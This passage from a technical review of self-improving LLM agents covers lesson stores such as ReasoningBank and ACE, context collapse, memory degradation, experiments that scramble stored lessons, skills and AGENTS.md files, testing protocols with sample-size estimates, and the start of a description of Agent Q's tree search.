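3. Have a model judge the attempt a success or a failure.
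4. Distil several lessons from the attempt. Successes yield strategies and failures yield pitfalls to avoid. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a fuller explanation.
5. Append the lessons to the store.

The system writes a task's lessons only after the agent has finished it, so they can't inflate the score on that task. On WebArena without its map tasks, the store raised success by 8.3 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 40.5% to 48.8%), 7.2 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 46.7% to 53.9%) and 4.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (from 41.7% to 46.3%). Agent Workflow Memory, a rival method that stores routines from successful attempts only, raised success by 3.6 points with Flash and 0.9 with Pro, and lowered it by 0.9 with Claude.

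The agent also took fewer steps. On shopping tasks, successful attempts dropped from an average of 6.8 steps to 4.7, while failed attempts dropped less, from 8.7 to 7.3, so the agent didn't save steps mainly by giving up sooner.

Ouyang and colleagues credit much of this to learning from failures. On the 187 shopping tasks, the success rate was 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. The difference is six tasks, which could easily be chance. When they gave failed attempts to Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts routines to imitate and has no obvious use for ones that didn't work, its success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2%.

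ReasoningBank can also make several attempts at a task before writing any lessons. The model then compares the attempts, keeps the patterns that recur and drops those that look accidental. With five attempts per shopping task, a randomly chosen attempt succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 49.7% when the system made only one. Because the attempt was chosen at random, the gain can't come from selecting the best one. Choosing the best of the five raised the success rate to 55.1%. The best-of-five rate was 52.4% when the system wrote lessons from each attempt separately, and 42.2% when it had no stored lessons.

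ReasoningBank never edits or deletes a lesson. That is manageable over several hundred tasks, but a store that only grows will eventually fill with duplicates and contradictions.

### When the model rewrites its own notes

An obvious remedy is to have the model tidy the store as it works. *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, a method that Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) first released in 2025, keeps a memory of strategies and code snippets that the model updates from its own work, without being given the correct answers. In the version that accumulates notes over time, the model rewrites the whole memory after each task.

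Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, ran this method on AppWorld and recorded one way it can fail. After 60 updates, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without notes.

They call this context collapse. A model asked to rewrite a long document can easily produce a summary instead, and this one discarded nearly everything without being told to. The next update starts from that summary, so the details are lost unless someone has kept an older version.

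This one dramatic case doesn't show how often collapse happens. A controlled comparison gives better evidence that rewriting hurts performance. The same researchers ran their system, ACE, with and without a rule limiting it to small edits. On AppWorld's normal test set, it completed 76.2% of tasks with the rule and 67.3% without it. The unadapted agent completed 63.7%.

### ACE: itemised notes and small edits

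ACE, short for "agentic context engineering", divides the work among three roles. In the main experiments, the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, plays all three:

1. The generator attempts a task with the current notes in its prompt, and marks which entries helped and which misled it.
2. The reflector reads the attempt, works out what went right or wrong, and states the lessons. It can revise them over several rounds.
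3. The curator turns the lessons into a few new or changed entries.

Ordinary code then merges these entries into the notes, so no model has to reproduce the whole document. Each entry has an ID, a short piece of advice, and two counters for how often it was helpful or harmful. The code also compares the meanings of entries numerically and removes near-duplicates, either after every update or only when the notes become too long for the prompt.

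The small edits seem to matter more than dividing the work among separate roles. Without a separate reflector or repeated passes over the training tasks, ACE completed 70.8% of the normal AppWorld tasks. Adding the reflector raised this to 72.0%, and going over the training tasks up to five times raised it to 76.2%.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested the method without giving the reflector the correct answers. The AppWorld scores below are averages of task and scenario completion over the normal and harder test sets. In FiNER, a model labels items in financial filings with one of 139 categories, and in Formula it does financial calculations.

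| Test | No notes | ACE with correct labels | ACE without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, learning on training tasks | 42.4% | 59.4% (+17.0) | 57.2% (+14.8) |
| FiNER, learning on training tasks | 70.7% | 78.3% (+7.6) | 71.1% (+0.4) |
| FiNER, learning during the test | 70.7% | 76.7% (+6.0) | 67.3% (−3.4) |
| Formula, learning during the test | 67.5% | 76.5% (+9.0) | 78.5% (+11.0) |

Labels made little difference on AppWorld, where the reflector can learn from error messages. A wrong category in a financial filing produces no error message, so without labels the reflector has to guess whether the answer was right, and a wrong guess leads to bad advice for the next filing.

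ACE did slightly better without labels on Formula, which complicates this account. Perhaps a model can check a calculation more easily than a category. On FiNER, ACE lost accuracy only with DeepSeek-V3.1. When it learned during the test without labels, it gained 3.9 points with gpt-oss-120b, 1.7 with GPT-5.1 and 1.1 with Llama 3.3 70B. Dynamic Cheatsheet lost between 2.4 and 10.8 points with all four models. Learning without feedback is therefore riskier, but it doesn't always reduce accuracy.

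ACE costs little to update, but its notes make prompts much longer. Processing FiNER as a stream cost $2.90, compared with $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet, which writes out its notes again each time. With ACE's notes in the prompt, an AppWorld agent read about 366,000 tokens per task, more than twice as many as without them. Caching offsets much of the added cost because the notes are the same at every step. In a test with GPT-5.1, it cut the cost of input tokens by 83%. Later attempts to repeat ACE's gains in accuracy have had mixed results.

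### Stores that get worse with use

Repeated updating can gradually make a store of lessons less useful, even without a sudden collapse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any stored lessons. The model went over these puzzles repeatedly, with access to the correct solutions, and updated its lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only about 53% of them. When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons.

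Part of that drop could be an artefact of choosing puzzles the model had already solved, since a model will usually do worse on a second run of such puzzles. In a larger and more convincing comparison on 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten runs was 58.5% with no lessons, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the fall between the first and tenth rounds.

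Three things could cause the decline. The model may lose information when it first condenses an attempt, it may damage old entries when it edits them, or the old entries may mislead it as it writes new ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues separated these by changing what the model could see and do during each update:

| How GPT-5.4 updates the store | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing entries | 43.2% |
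| Only adds entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes entries but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw attempts and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

A flawed lesson seems to do much of its harm by influencing later lessons. Forbidding rewrites recovered 6.8 points, and hiding the old entries recovered another 20. The paper calls rewriting the most damaging step, but its figures fit this explanation at least as well.

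Stronger models don't escape the problem. The researchers gave four of them full control over their own notes, including the freedom to inspect, revise and delete entries:

| Model | No notes | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some drop from the peak is expected, since the highest of many noisy measurements is usually a lucky one. But two of the four models finished at least ten points below where they started, and only Claude Sonnet 5 kept any of its gain. Prompt length doesn't explain these declines, because padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points.

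Keeping raw attempts is a strong alternative to keeping notes, though not always the best one. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 54% of tasks with no store, 90% with raw attempts in its prompt, and 79% with ACE's notes written without labels. On AppWorld, the notes worked better than raw attempts for Claude Haiku 4.5, which succeeded on 68% of tasks with no store, 66% with raw attempts, and 74% with the notes. Raw attempts also take up far more space than notes, so an agent used for a long time can't keep them all in its prompt.

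*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, concludes from this study that the harm depends on how much the model has written and not on any single bad entry. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues' own evidence includes a case where a single entry did harm. In one WebShop memory store, a workflow led the agent to keep clicking through to the next page when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and deleting that workflow raised the success rate.

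Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, looked more closely at how stored lessons break tasks that an agent can already do. They collected 355 failures, across five memory systems, on tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved in all three of its runs without a store. A model judge compared each failure with one of the successful runs. It traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed:

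- In 70 cases the item was wrong.
- In 41 it was valid but didn't apply to the task.
- In 45 the agent misused a valid item.
- In 28 the agent followed one item when the store held a better one.

The other 171 showed no link to the store, and many were probably ordinary variation, since the agent doesn't always succeed. In one of the traceable cases, the store contained an ALFWorld rule that a lamp task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. The model had drawn this rule from an attempt that contradicts it, but the agent had access only to the rule.

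Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, therefore links each lesson to a summary of its source attempt and to the full record. The agent sees all the lessons and can open the record when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failure. The agent's average score over eight test sets was 79.5% without a store, 87.0% with the lessons alone and 90.2% with the links. The links also reduced the share of previously solved tasks that the agent failed, from 6.5% to 4.5%.

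WikiTrace, which reached 87.0%, writes lessons from each attempt separately and never edits them, much like the best of the lesson-writing methods in the ARC-AGI comparison. ExpeL, which keeps revising one list, reached 80.3% from the same practice attempts. This is only weak evidence that leaving lessons unedited works better, because the two methods also differ in other ways, including whether they learn from failures.

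### Rules for maintaining a store

It is better to admit attempts only after the strictest check available, and to stop adding them if the only check is weak. Xiong and colleagues' driving agent did worse with attempts that a model judge had approved than with its original examples. Occasional bad entries are tolerable. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues had ACE's reflector give deliberately harmful advice at every fifth step, accuracy on FiNER fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. With harmful advice at every step, it fell to 66.7%, below the score with no notes. In the every-fifth-step test, the other steps used correct labels, so the result doesn't show that ACE could tolerate a judge that keeps making the same mistake.

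An agent should wait for more than one attempt before writing a general rule, because a single reflection can produce a flawed lesson that repeated retrieval then carries into later tasks. *Hippo* (2026) identifies this danger and, like ReasoningBank, addresses it by first comparing several attempts at the same task.

Separate stores for different kinds of work are better than one shared store, at least when the whole store goes into the prompt. In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran five methods on six benchmarks, with 50 tasks from each. GPT-5.4 averaged 45.8% with no store. With ACE, it averaged 47.1% when each benchmark had its own notes and 42.4% when one set of notes covered a shuffled mixture of all six. Methods that retrieve only a few relevant entries handled the mixture better. The best of them, A-Mem, reached 50.4%, but nearly all of its gain came from one customer-service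 benchmark where its results varied widely between runs. Gains were also uneven in *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), where the coding agent Codex gained 28 points on one group of tasks by updating its store but improved in only 10 of 24 task streams and got worse in 8.

The model should write each new lesson from the attempt alone, without the old lessons in its context, and a program should merge it into the store. This follows from the 20-point difference in the ARC-AGI comparison. The program should also reject any update that removes a large share of the store at once. Even a limit as loose as half the store would have blocked the rewrite that cut it from 18,282 tokens to 122.

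Entries should become harder to change as evidence for them accumulates. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), lessons from new tasks interfered with an agent's performance on old ones. The interference shrank substantially when entries with repeated support were made harder to change. However, the support came from the agent's own checks, so a mistake that those checks repeatedly supported could also become hard to change.

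It makes sense to delete entries that the agent seldom retrieves. With the strict filter, doing so cut Xiong and colleagues' hospital store from 1,012 records to 302, and accuracy stayed at 39%. Rare but important cases are the exception. A person may want to protect a rule about irreversible payments, for example, even if the agent hasn't needed it for months.

An agent should delete entries with a poor record only if the judgments behind that record are reliable. Xiong and colleagues removed records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results on average. When they judged results by the correct answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a model judged the results, the same rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model's errors caused useful examples to be removed. ACE counts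 how often each entry was helpful or harmful, which carries a similar risk because the generator itself labels the entries that helped.

Finally, saving a copy of the store at regular intervals and testing each copy on the same tasks makes it possible to undo a bad update. *SEAGym* (2026) does this with 80 tasks, so it can show which ones an update fixed and which it broke. In one case, performance collapsed because an update had broken the format of the messages between the agent and the model. The lessons were still in the store, but someone looking only at the average score might have deleted them.

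Agents can fail by chance on tasks they have solved before, so such a test should run the old copy again alongside the new one, several times if the budget allows, before anyone decides which to keep. When Lee and colleagues reran their agent with no store, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved in most of its earlier runs. At that rate, an agent that had solved 60 of the 80 tasks would fail about six of them on a rerun even if the store had not changed.

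## Testing whether the guidelines caused the improvement

An agent may score higher with guidelines without following them, because the extra text may make it plan more carefully, whatever the text contains. The agent might also have gained as much from using the same computation on a second attempt, and luck alone can produce a gain of a few points. In the AutoGuide experiments, describing the agent's situation without giving a lesson seemed to add six points on WebShop.

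*VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of 111 coding tasks, includes a control for the effect of extra text. Before each task, the agent received either a lesson from a relevant earlier fix or a passage of everyday sentences unrelated to software. The lesson cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average attempt from 50.3 steps to 47.6, but the irrelevant passage cut it to 47.1. Without the control, the lesson's content would have seemed to cause the reduction. The irrelevant passage didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models that received it.

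### Scrambling the lessons

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents depend on the experience they are given. The group, which did not develop ExpeL, studied the systems ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, in which several agents share a store. The experiments covered 13 models, from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nine environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, WebArena, four sets of knowledge questions and two sets of math problems.

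The researchers call an agent faithful to its experience if changing the experience changes what the agent does. They altered the agent's past trajectories and its condensed lessons separately, then measured its success rate.

| Change | Past trajectories | Condensed lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied | Only the heading remains | Only the heading remains |
| Shuffled | Steps appear in random order | Not used |
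| Corrupted | Not used | Error markers replace some words |
| Swapped | Trajectories from unrelated tasks | Remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Filler | Not used | Rows of dots, asterisks and other symbols |

Agents depended heavily on the trajectories and much less on the lessons. In G-Memory, GPT-5.2 solved 75.4% of ALFWorld tasks, but only 47.0% when the steps of the agents' own past trajectories were out of order. Qwen3-235B fell from 78.4% to 47.8% when unrelated trajectories replaced the curated ones. It still solved 77.6%, one task fewer out of 134, when filler replaced its lessons. Using ExpeL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53% of HotpotQA questions correctly with intact lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones.

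A large drop after scrambling the trajectories can overstate how much they had been helping, because the agent may learn to act in the scrambled order. Emptying the agents' own past trajectories lowered Qwen3-235B's score by only 6.8 points.

Perhaps the agents neglected the lessons because they had trajectories to copy. ReasoningBank stores no trajectories, so Zhao and colleagues used it to test this. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks. Yet corrupted lessons, irrelevant remarks and filler worked about as well as the real lessons, and sometimes slightly better. Two Qwen3 models and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly insensitive to the changes. ReasoningBank's instructions may partly explain this, since the agent has to discuss each lesson before it acts, which could prompt useful thinking even when the lesson is useless.

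### Lessons that made the agent fail

Zhao and colleagues also examined WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. They sorted these failures into three kinds:

- The lesson distracted the agent from the user's request. Asked for the refund on a cancelled order, including shipping, one agent recalled advice not to open an order whose total was already visible. It reported $2,126.32. Without lessons, it opened the order details and reported $365.42.
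- The agent relied on a wrong assumption about the website. While looking for Anker chargers, it saw unrelated products, followed a lesson about incomplete search results and told the user that there were none. Without lessons, it pressed Enter after typing the search and found them.
- The agent drew a conclusion too early. Asked for the most recent order still being processed, it named one that had been cancelled.

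Distraction accounted for 61–87% of these failures in the two Qwen3 models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, distraction was the most common failure on shopping and content-management tasks, but premature conclusions were more common on the forum and map tasks.

Some of these failures may have other causes. The two refund amounts came from different orders, so the advice about opening orders can't be the whole explanation. Agents also fail by chance on tasks they have solved before, as Lee and colleagues found when they reran an agent with no store.

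Scrambling the lessons appears to make little difference, yet an agent that cites a lesson and acts on it is clearly using the lesson's content. Both could be true if lessons help on some tasks and hurt on others, because scrambling them could then change many individual results without changing the average. Researchers should therefore compare results task by task.

### Measuring influence inside the model

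For the Qwen3 models, Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each part of an ExpeL prompt influenced the output. They divided the prompt into instructions, lessons, past trajectories and the current attempt, then used an approximation of a method called integrated gradients:

influence of a part = average of ‖∂L / ∂xᵢ‖ over its tokens

Here L is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns its output a lower probability, and xᵢ is the vector of numbers that represents token i. A part has a high score if small changes to its tokens' vectors would change the loss a lot.

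The lessons had low scores in every layer of the network. Past trajectories had moderate scores, and the current attempt had the highest scores in the later layers. The pattern was the same in models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion weights, so the larger models didn't seem to make more use of the lessons.

However, the researchers took this measurement just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had sent the agent to the right page ten steps earlier, its effect would by then be visible only through the current attempt, and the lesson itself could score close to zero. The scores also don't track useful content perfectly, since an empty heading scored higher in the early layers than the lessons it replaced.

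### What else could explain the weak reliance?

The corruption may have been too mild. In the published example, error markers replace a few words, but the lesson is still readable as advice to look up an exact name when search results are ambiguous. Visible markers also warn the agent that something is wrong. For this reason, *HiMPO* (2026), which tests how agents assign credit to their memories, uses plausible but wrong text instead. But mild corruption can't explain why filler worked so well.

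Zhao and colleagues point out that many of the original lessons were vague or generic, so removing them may have made little difference. In other cases the model may already know enough to do the task without the lessons. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that each require several lookups, Qwen3-32B answered 62% correctly with intact experience and 63–65% after any of the changes, including changes to trajectories.

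Several of these tests used only 100 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about ten points either way. The 30-point drops on ALFWorld are far too large to be due to chance, but a real five-point benefit from lessons could easily go unnoticed.

Timing may matter too. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, let agents choose when to request stored experience. To test whether the content mattered, the researchers then returned nothing to each request. Success rates fell by 1.3 to 8.0 points in all 12 comparisons, which covered two models, two systems and three environments. This suggests that content matters more when the agent has requested it. But GPT-5.2 almost never requested experience, and with ReasoningBank it made no requests at all.

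None of these experiments tested AutoGuide's state-by-state selection of guidelines. The presence of guidelines alone can't explain AutoGuide's lead over ExpeL's rules on WebArena's forum tasks, since both agents had guidelines. A direct test would give AutoGuide's agent deliberately wrong guidelines in the right states.

There is good evidence that the content of stored text can determine whether an agent succeeds. In an early version of *Hippo*, the model writing the lessons could see reference answers. After a GitLab task whose answer was "N/A", it wrote a lesson to return N/A if no repository had enough stars. Three related tasks had matching repositories, but the agent answered N/A and failed all eight attempts at each. In a later version, the lesson was to sort the repositories by stars and check the counts, and all 24 attempts succeeded. Two parts of the system changed between the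 versions, so the comparison doesn't show which change improved the lesson.

A larger experiment in *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) tested individual memories on tasks whose answers they contained and on matched tasks whose answers they lacked. The memory helped in 36.0% of the first group and 6.8% of the second. This doesn't contradict the findings about lessons, because looking up a stored fact is easier than applying a general rule.

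### Why did wrong labels do so little harm?

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that ReasoningBank is robust to wrong labels. But the scrambling experiments suggest that bad lessons did little harm because the agent made little use of the lessons in general.

One experiment could distinguish the two. Researchers would take a fixed set of attempts, write lessons from them with different labels, and test every version on the same held-out tasks:

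| Store | Expected result if the agent uses the content | Expected result if any text helps |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from correct labels | Improvement | Improvement |
| Lessons with 30% of labels wrong | Similar improvement, if the lessons are robust | Similar improvement |
| Lessons rewritten to recommend the opposite | Harm | Similar improvement |
| Filler of the same length | No improvement | Similar improvement |

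Only the last two rows can distinguish the explanations, and the experiment Ouyang and colleagues ran covered only the first two. Zhao and colleagues' filler results fit the right-hand column. ACE lost accuracy when it received harmful advice at every step, which fits the middle column. But ACE is a different system, and an agent may rely on content in some tasks and not in others.

Extra text does not reliably help. *MIRIX-2.0* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna did worse with ReasoningBank than with no memory on both ALFWorld and WebShop. That paper presents a rival memory system, so its comparison deserves some caution.

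### Can an agent diagnose its own mistakes?

An agent's success rate depends on both the quality of a lesson and the agent's ability to apply it. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2026) measured the two separately, using 1,821 annotated attempts from six environments. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 recognised whether an attempt had room for improvement about 94% of the time, but both correctly detected, located and explained the failure less than 30% of the time.

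To test whether an agent avoids a known mistake, it is first shown a recorded attempt containing that mistake, followed by up to nine attempts without it. The agent then starts in another recorded situation, just before the same kind of mistake would occur. On Jericho, a set of text adventure games, Qwen3-32B avoided the mistake 30.1% of the time with ReAct and 43.1% with ReMem, the best of the memory methods. Its average progress in the games barely changed, from 23.5% to 23.8%, so a success rate alone would not have shown this improvement. With GPT-4.1, the best method barely beat ReAct on Jericho (32.2% against 31.3%) but avoided mistakes almost twice as often as ReAct on ALFWorld (35.8% against 18.5%).

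A correct diagnosis seems to matter a good deal. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided a repeat 48.5% of the time after a fully correct diagnosis and 37.3% of the time otherwise. Finding where the mistake happened wasn't enough, since agents whose model had found the right steps avoided a repeat slightly less often than the rest (34.6% against 39.6%). This is a correlation, and mistakes that are easy to explain may also be easy to avoid. The automatic check for whether an agent had avoided a mistake was only 81.8% accurate.

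Lessons also had less effect as more attempts followed them. When agents immediately used a lesson from a different Jericho subtask, every memory method made less progress than ReAct. The agents were applying details that didn't fit the new situation.

### Skills and context files

Developers already give agents a lot of written guidance, often as "skills", which are folders of procedures that can include scripts and reference files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, hydrology and cybersecurity. Skills curated by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness.

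For three of these combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before starting each task. The table shows the change, in percentage points, compared with having no skills.

| Agent | Curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Some of the self-written skills contained errors stated with confidence. In other cases, the agent never found the skills it had written, or writing them took the place of work on the task. The experiment therefore doesn't measure only the quality of the text. More importantly, the agents wrote these skills before attempting the tasks, so they had no experience to draw on. The result is a reason to be cautious about asking a model to write down what it already knows, but it doesn't show that lessons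 from real attempts are harmful.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that self-written skills lowered scores by an average of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark. Both the models and the tasks have changed since then, so the difference doesn't mean agents have become worse at writing skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) counts 79 tasks that appear in both the current set of 87 and an earlier set of 86, and some of those 79 have new instructions or environments.

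The gain from curated skills is probably real, but the skills also make prompts longer, and Li and colleagues call for controls of the same length. The gain may also be smaller in everyday use. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load, and again when irrelevant skills were mixed in.

Coding agents often receive a context file, such as AGENTS.md, that describes a software project and how to work on it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less-known projects whose developers had written such files. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. The developers' own files raised the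 success rate by 2.4 points. All three differences in success are small enough to be due to chance, especially as each agent tried each task only once.

The agents did act on the guideline files. They used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. They also ran more tests and read more files. Showing that an agent follows its guidelines therefore doesn't show that they help, since the agent may be doing extra work that the task didn't need.

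### When the test is at fault

Guidelines can also fail to help because the failures that prompted them had little to do with the agent. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, Hu (2026) studied agents that are given each task only once and have to carry lessons forward to the next.

Hu first gave the part of ACE that writes the notes its own memory, so that it could learn to write better notes. Neither of the two versions of this change reliably outperformed ordinary ACE on AppWorld. With a smaller model, the added memory led to much longer notes and worse results.

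The thesis then tested ordinary ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with tasks spread over 32 applications, and found no consistent improvement over agents that didn't learn. AppWorld's tasks are closely related and keep using the same apps, so a lesson from one often applies to another. Toolathlon's tasks are more varied, but the experiment couldn't show whether this was why ACE didn't consistently help.

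Hu built an automated audit and applied it to 74 tasks that agents often failed. The audit reported problems with the benchmark in all 74, and well-supported agent errors in only 35. For the other 39, a system that blames the agent for every failure could easily learn a lesson about a mistake the agent never made.

Hu chose tasks with many failures, so these figures don't show that all of Toolathlon is defective. A task can also have a problem that didn't cause the agent's failure. An audit that finds problems in every task should also be run on tasks that agents usually solve, to see how often it finds problems there.

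### A test protocol

The following procedure tests whether guidelines help, and whether their content is the reason:

1. Set aside the test tasks before writing any guidelines, and keep variants of a task on the same side of the split. Fang and colleagues' tips raised task completion by 12.3 points on development tasks that had supplied some of the tips, but by only 3.6 points on held-out tasks. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) similarly finds that a lesson which improves its original task isn't necessarily safe to keep.
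2. Check a sample of the tasks and their scoring by hand, including some that the agent usually solves.
3. Run the agent with the real guidelines, with plausible but wrong guidelines, and with irrelevant text. All three should have the same length and format, and appear at the same moments.
4. Run it without guidelines at the same total cost. Jayaram and colleagues' full set of 191 guidelines raised token use by 78%, which would pay for a second attempt at about three-quarters of the tasks. The budget should also include a share of the cost of writing the guidelines.
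5. Run every task several times in each condition, resetting the environment each time. If possible, repeat the learning phase too, since identical learning runs can produce stores of different quality.
6. Record whether the agent takes the recommended action when a guideline applies, as well as whether it completes the task.
7. Compare the conditions task by task. To calculate the margin of error, resample whole tasks with all their runs, because repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence.

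Comparing the real guidelines with wrong ones tests whether the agent relies on their content, and comparing them with irrelevant text tests whether that content helps. Both comparisons are necessary because, if the real guidelines beat only the wrong ones, the wrong ones may have made the agent perform worse.

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) applied a similar standard to small coding models that retry failed programs. Information about an error counted as useful only if it beat both an ordinary retry and a placebo with the same format, each with four attempts. Of 40 hard problems, the models passed the public tests on 10 with the real information and on 12 with the placebo. Without the placebo, it would have been easy to credit the error information with those 10 solutions. The models had at most 1.5 billion weights, so larger ones may do better.

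### How many tasks are enough?

For a comparison on the same tasks, the number required is roughly

n = 7.84 × (V + N/r) ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest improvement worth detecting and r is the number of runs per task in each condition. N is the share of tasks whose result would change between two identical runs, and V is the variance of the guidelines' true effect from task to task. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of size d at the usual 5% significance level.

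About 32 of 168 AppWorld tasks changed outcome between identical runs in Jayaram and colleagues' experiments, so N = 0.20 is a reasonable starting point. Suppose V is 0.05, which means that the effect typically varies by about 22 points between tasks. To detect a five-point improvement:

- With one run per task, n = 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or 784 tasks.
- With four runs per task, n = 7.84 × 0.10 ÷ 0.0025, or about 314 tasks.

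Running each task four times reduces the number of tasks needed but increases the total number of runs per condition from 784 to 1,256. New tasks are therefore a better use of money when they are available. Even unlimited repeats would require about 157 tasks, because repeating the same tasks doesn't measure how the guidelines would affect other tasks.

Under these assumptions, a comparison on AppWorld's 168 normal test tasks can reliably detect a difference of about 11 points with one run per task, or 7 points with four. This estimate agrees fairly well with *VibeMemBench*, where 111 tasks with four runs each gave margins of error of about four to six points. Useful lessons raised success by 1.1 to 4.5 points for four of the five models in *VibeMemBench*, but all of these gains could have been due to chance.

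Separating the effect of the guidelines' content from the effect of their presentation takes even more tasks. If half of a five-point gain comes from the content, the difference between real guidelines and irrelevant text is only 2.5 points. Detecting it would take about 1,250 tasks with four runs each, which is more tasks than WebArena contains.

Testing a guideline only on tasks where its condition applies requires fewer runs. If the condition applies to one task in five, an overall gain of five points means a gain of 25 points on those tasks, which a tester could detect with a few dozen of them. The tester has to choose the tasks before seeing the results, and should still run some other tasks to check that the guideline does no harm on them.

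## Searching over actions and training on what the search finds

An agent can ignore a written guideline, and the scrambling experiments suggest that it often does. Training on what a search finds depends less on whether the agent heeds what it reads, because training changes the model's weights.

Agent Q, the booking system that researchers at the company MultiOn and Stanford University published in August 2024, combines search and training in one procedure. Newer methods have scored higher, but it is still a good example of how the two fit together.

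The main reason to search before training is credit assignment. Two ordinary attempts at a booking may differ in a dozen places, so it is hard to tell from their results how much any single click mattered. A search gives a cleaner comparison by trying different next actions from the same page with the same history.

### How the search works

In Agent Q, a state consists of the agent's earlier actions and the current web page. An action is text containing some reasoning and a command, such as clicking a button or typing in a box. The search builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action.

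A chess program can list every legal move, but a web page with a text box allows an almost unlimited number of actions. Putta and colleagues therefore have the language model propose a few. Each round of the search has four phases:

1. Selection: starting from the first page, follow the action with the highest score at each step until reaching a state that the search hasn't explored yet.
2. Expansion: have the model propose K actions for this state. A critic, built from the same base model, picks the most promising one, then the best of the rest, and so on until it has ranked them all.
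3. Simulation: take one of the new actions, using the ranking as a guide, and let the agent continue in its usual way until the task ends.
4. Backpropagation: give the attempt a reward R, normally 1 for success and 0 for failure, and use it to update the value of every action on the path.

The K proposals are useful only if they differ. MultiOn's *EOY Team and Business Updates* mentions making them more varied by raising the randomness of the model's sampling or changing the prompt.

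These four phases are standard in Monte Carlo tree search, a method made famous by Go-playing programs. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) had already applied them to language models, but there the model also predicted the result of each action. Agent Q acts in a real browser, so it can't be misled by a wrongly predicted page, but every branch it explores has real effects on the website.

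### One selection, worked through

During selection, the search has to balance two aims. It should return to actions that have worked well, and it should also try actions it knows little about. Agent Q scores each action a in state s as follows:

score(a) = Q(s, a) + c × √( ln N(s) ÷ (1 + N(s, a)) )

Q(s, a) is the average result of the attempts in which the search took action a in state s. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has taken the action there. The second term is a bonus for novelty, which shrinks as the search tries the action more often. The exploration constant c scales this bonus.

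Suppose the search has visited a page 10 times, c is 1, and attempts can earn partial scores, as they do in WebShop. The agent has tried three actions:

| Action | Average result | Visits | Novelty bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.57 | 1.17 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 0.76 | 1.26 |
| C | 0.0 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The search picks B, although A has the better record, because three visits are weak evidence that B is worse. Once the attempt ends, the search updates B with the result:

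new Q = (old Q × old N + R) ÷ (old N + 1)

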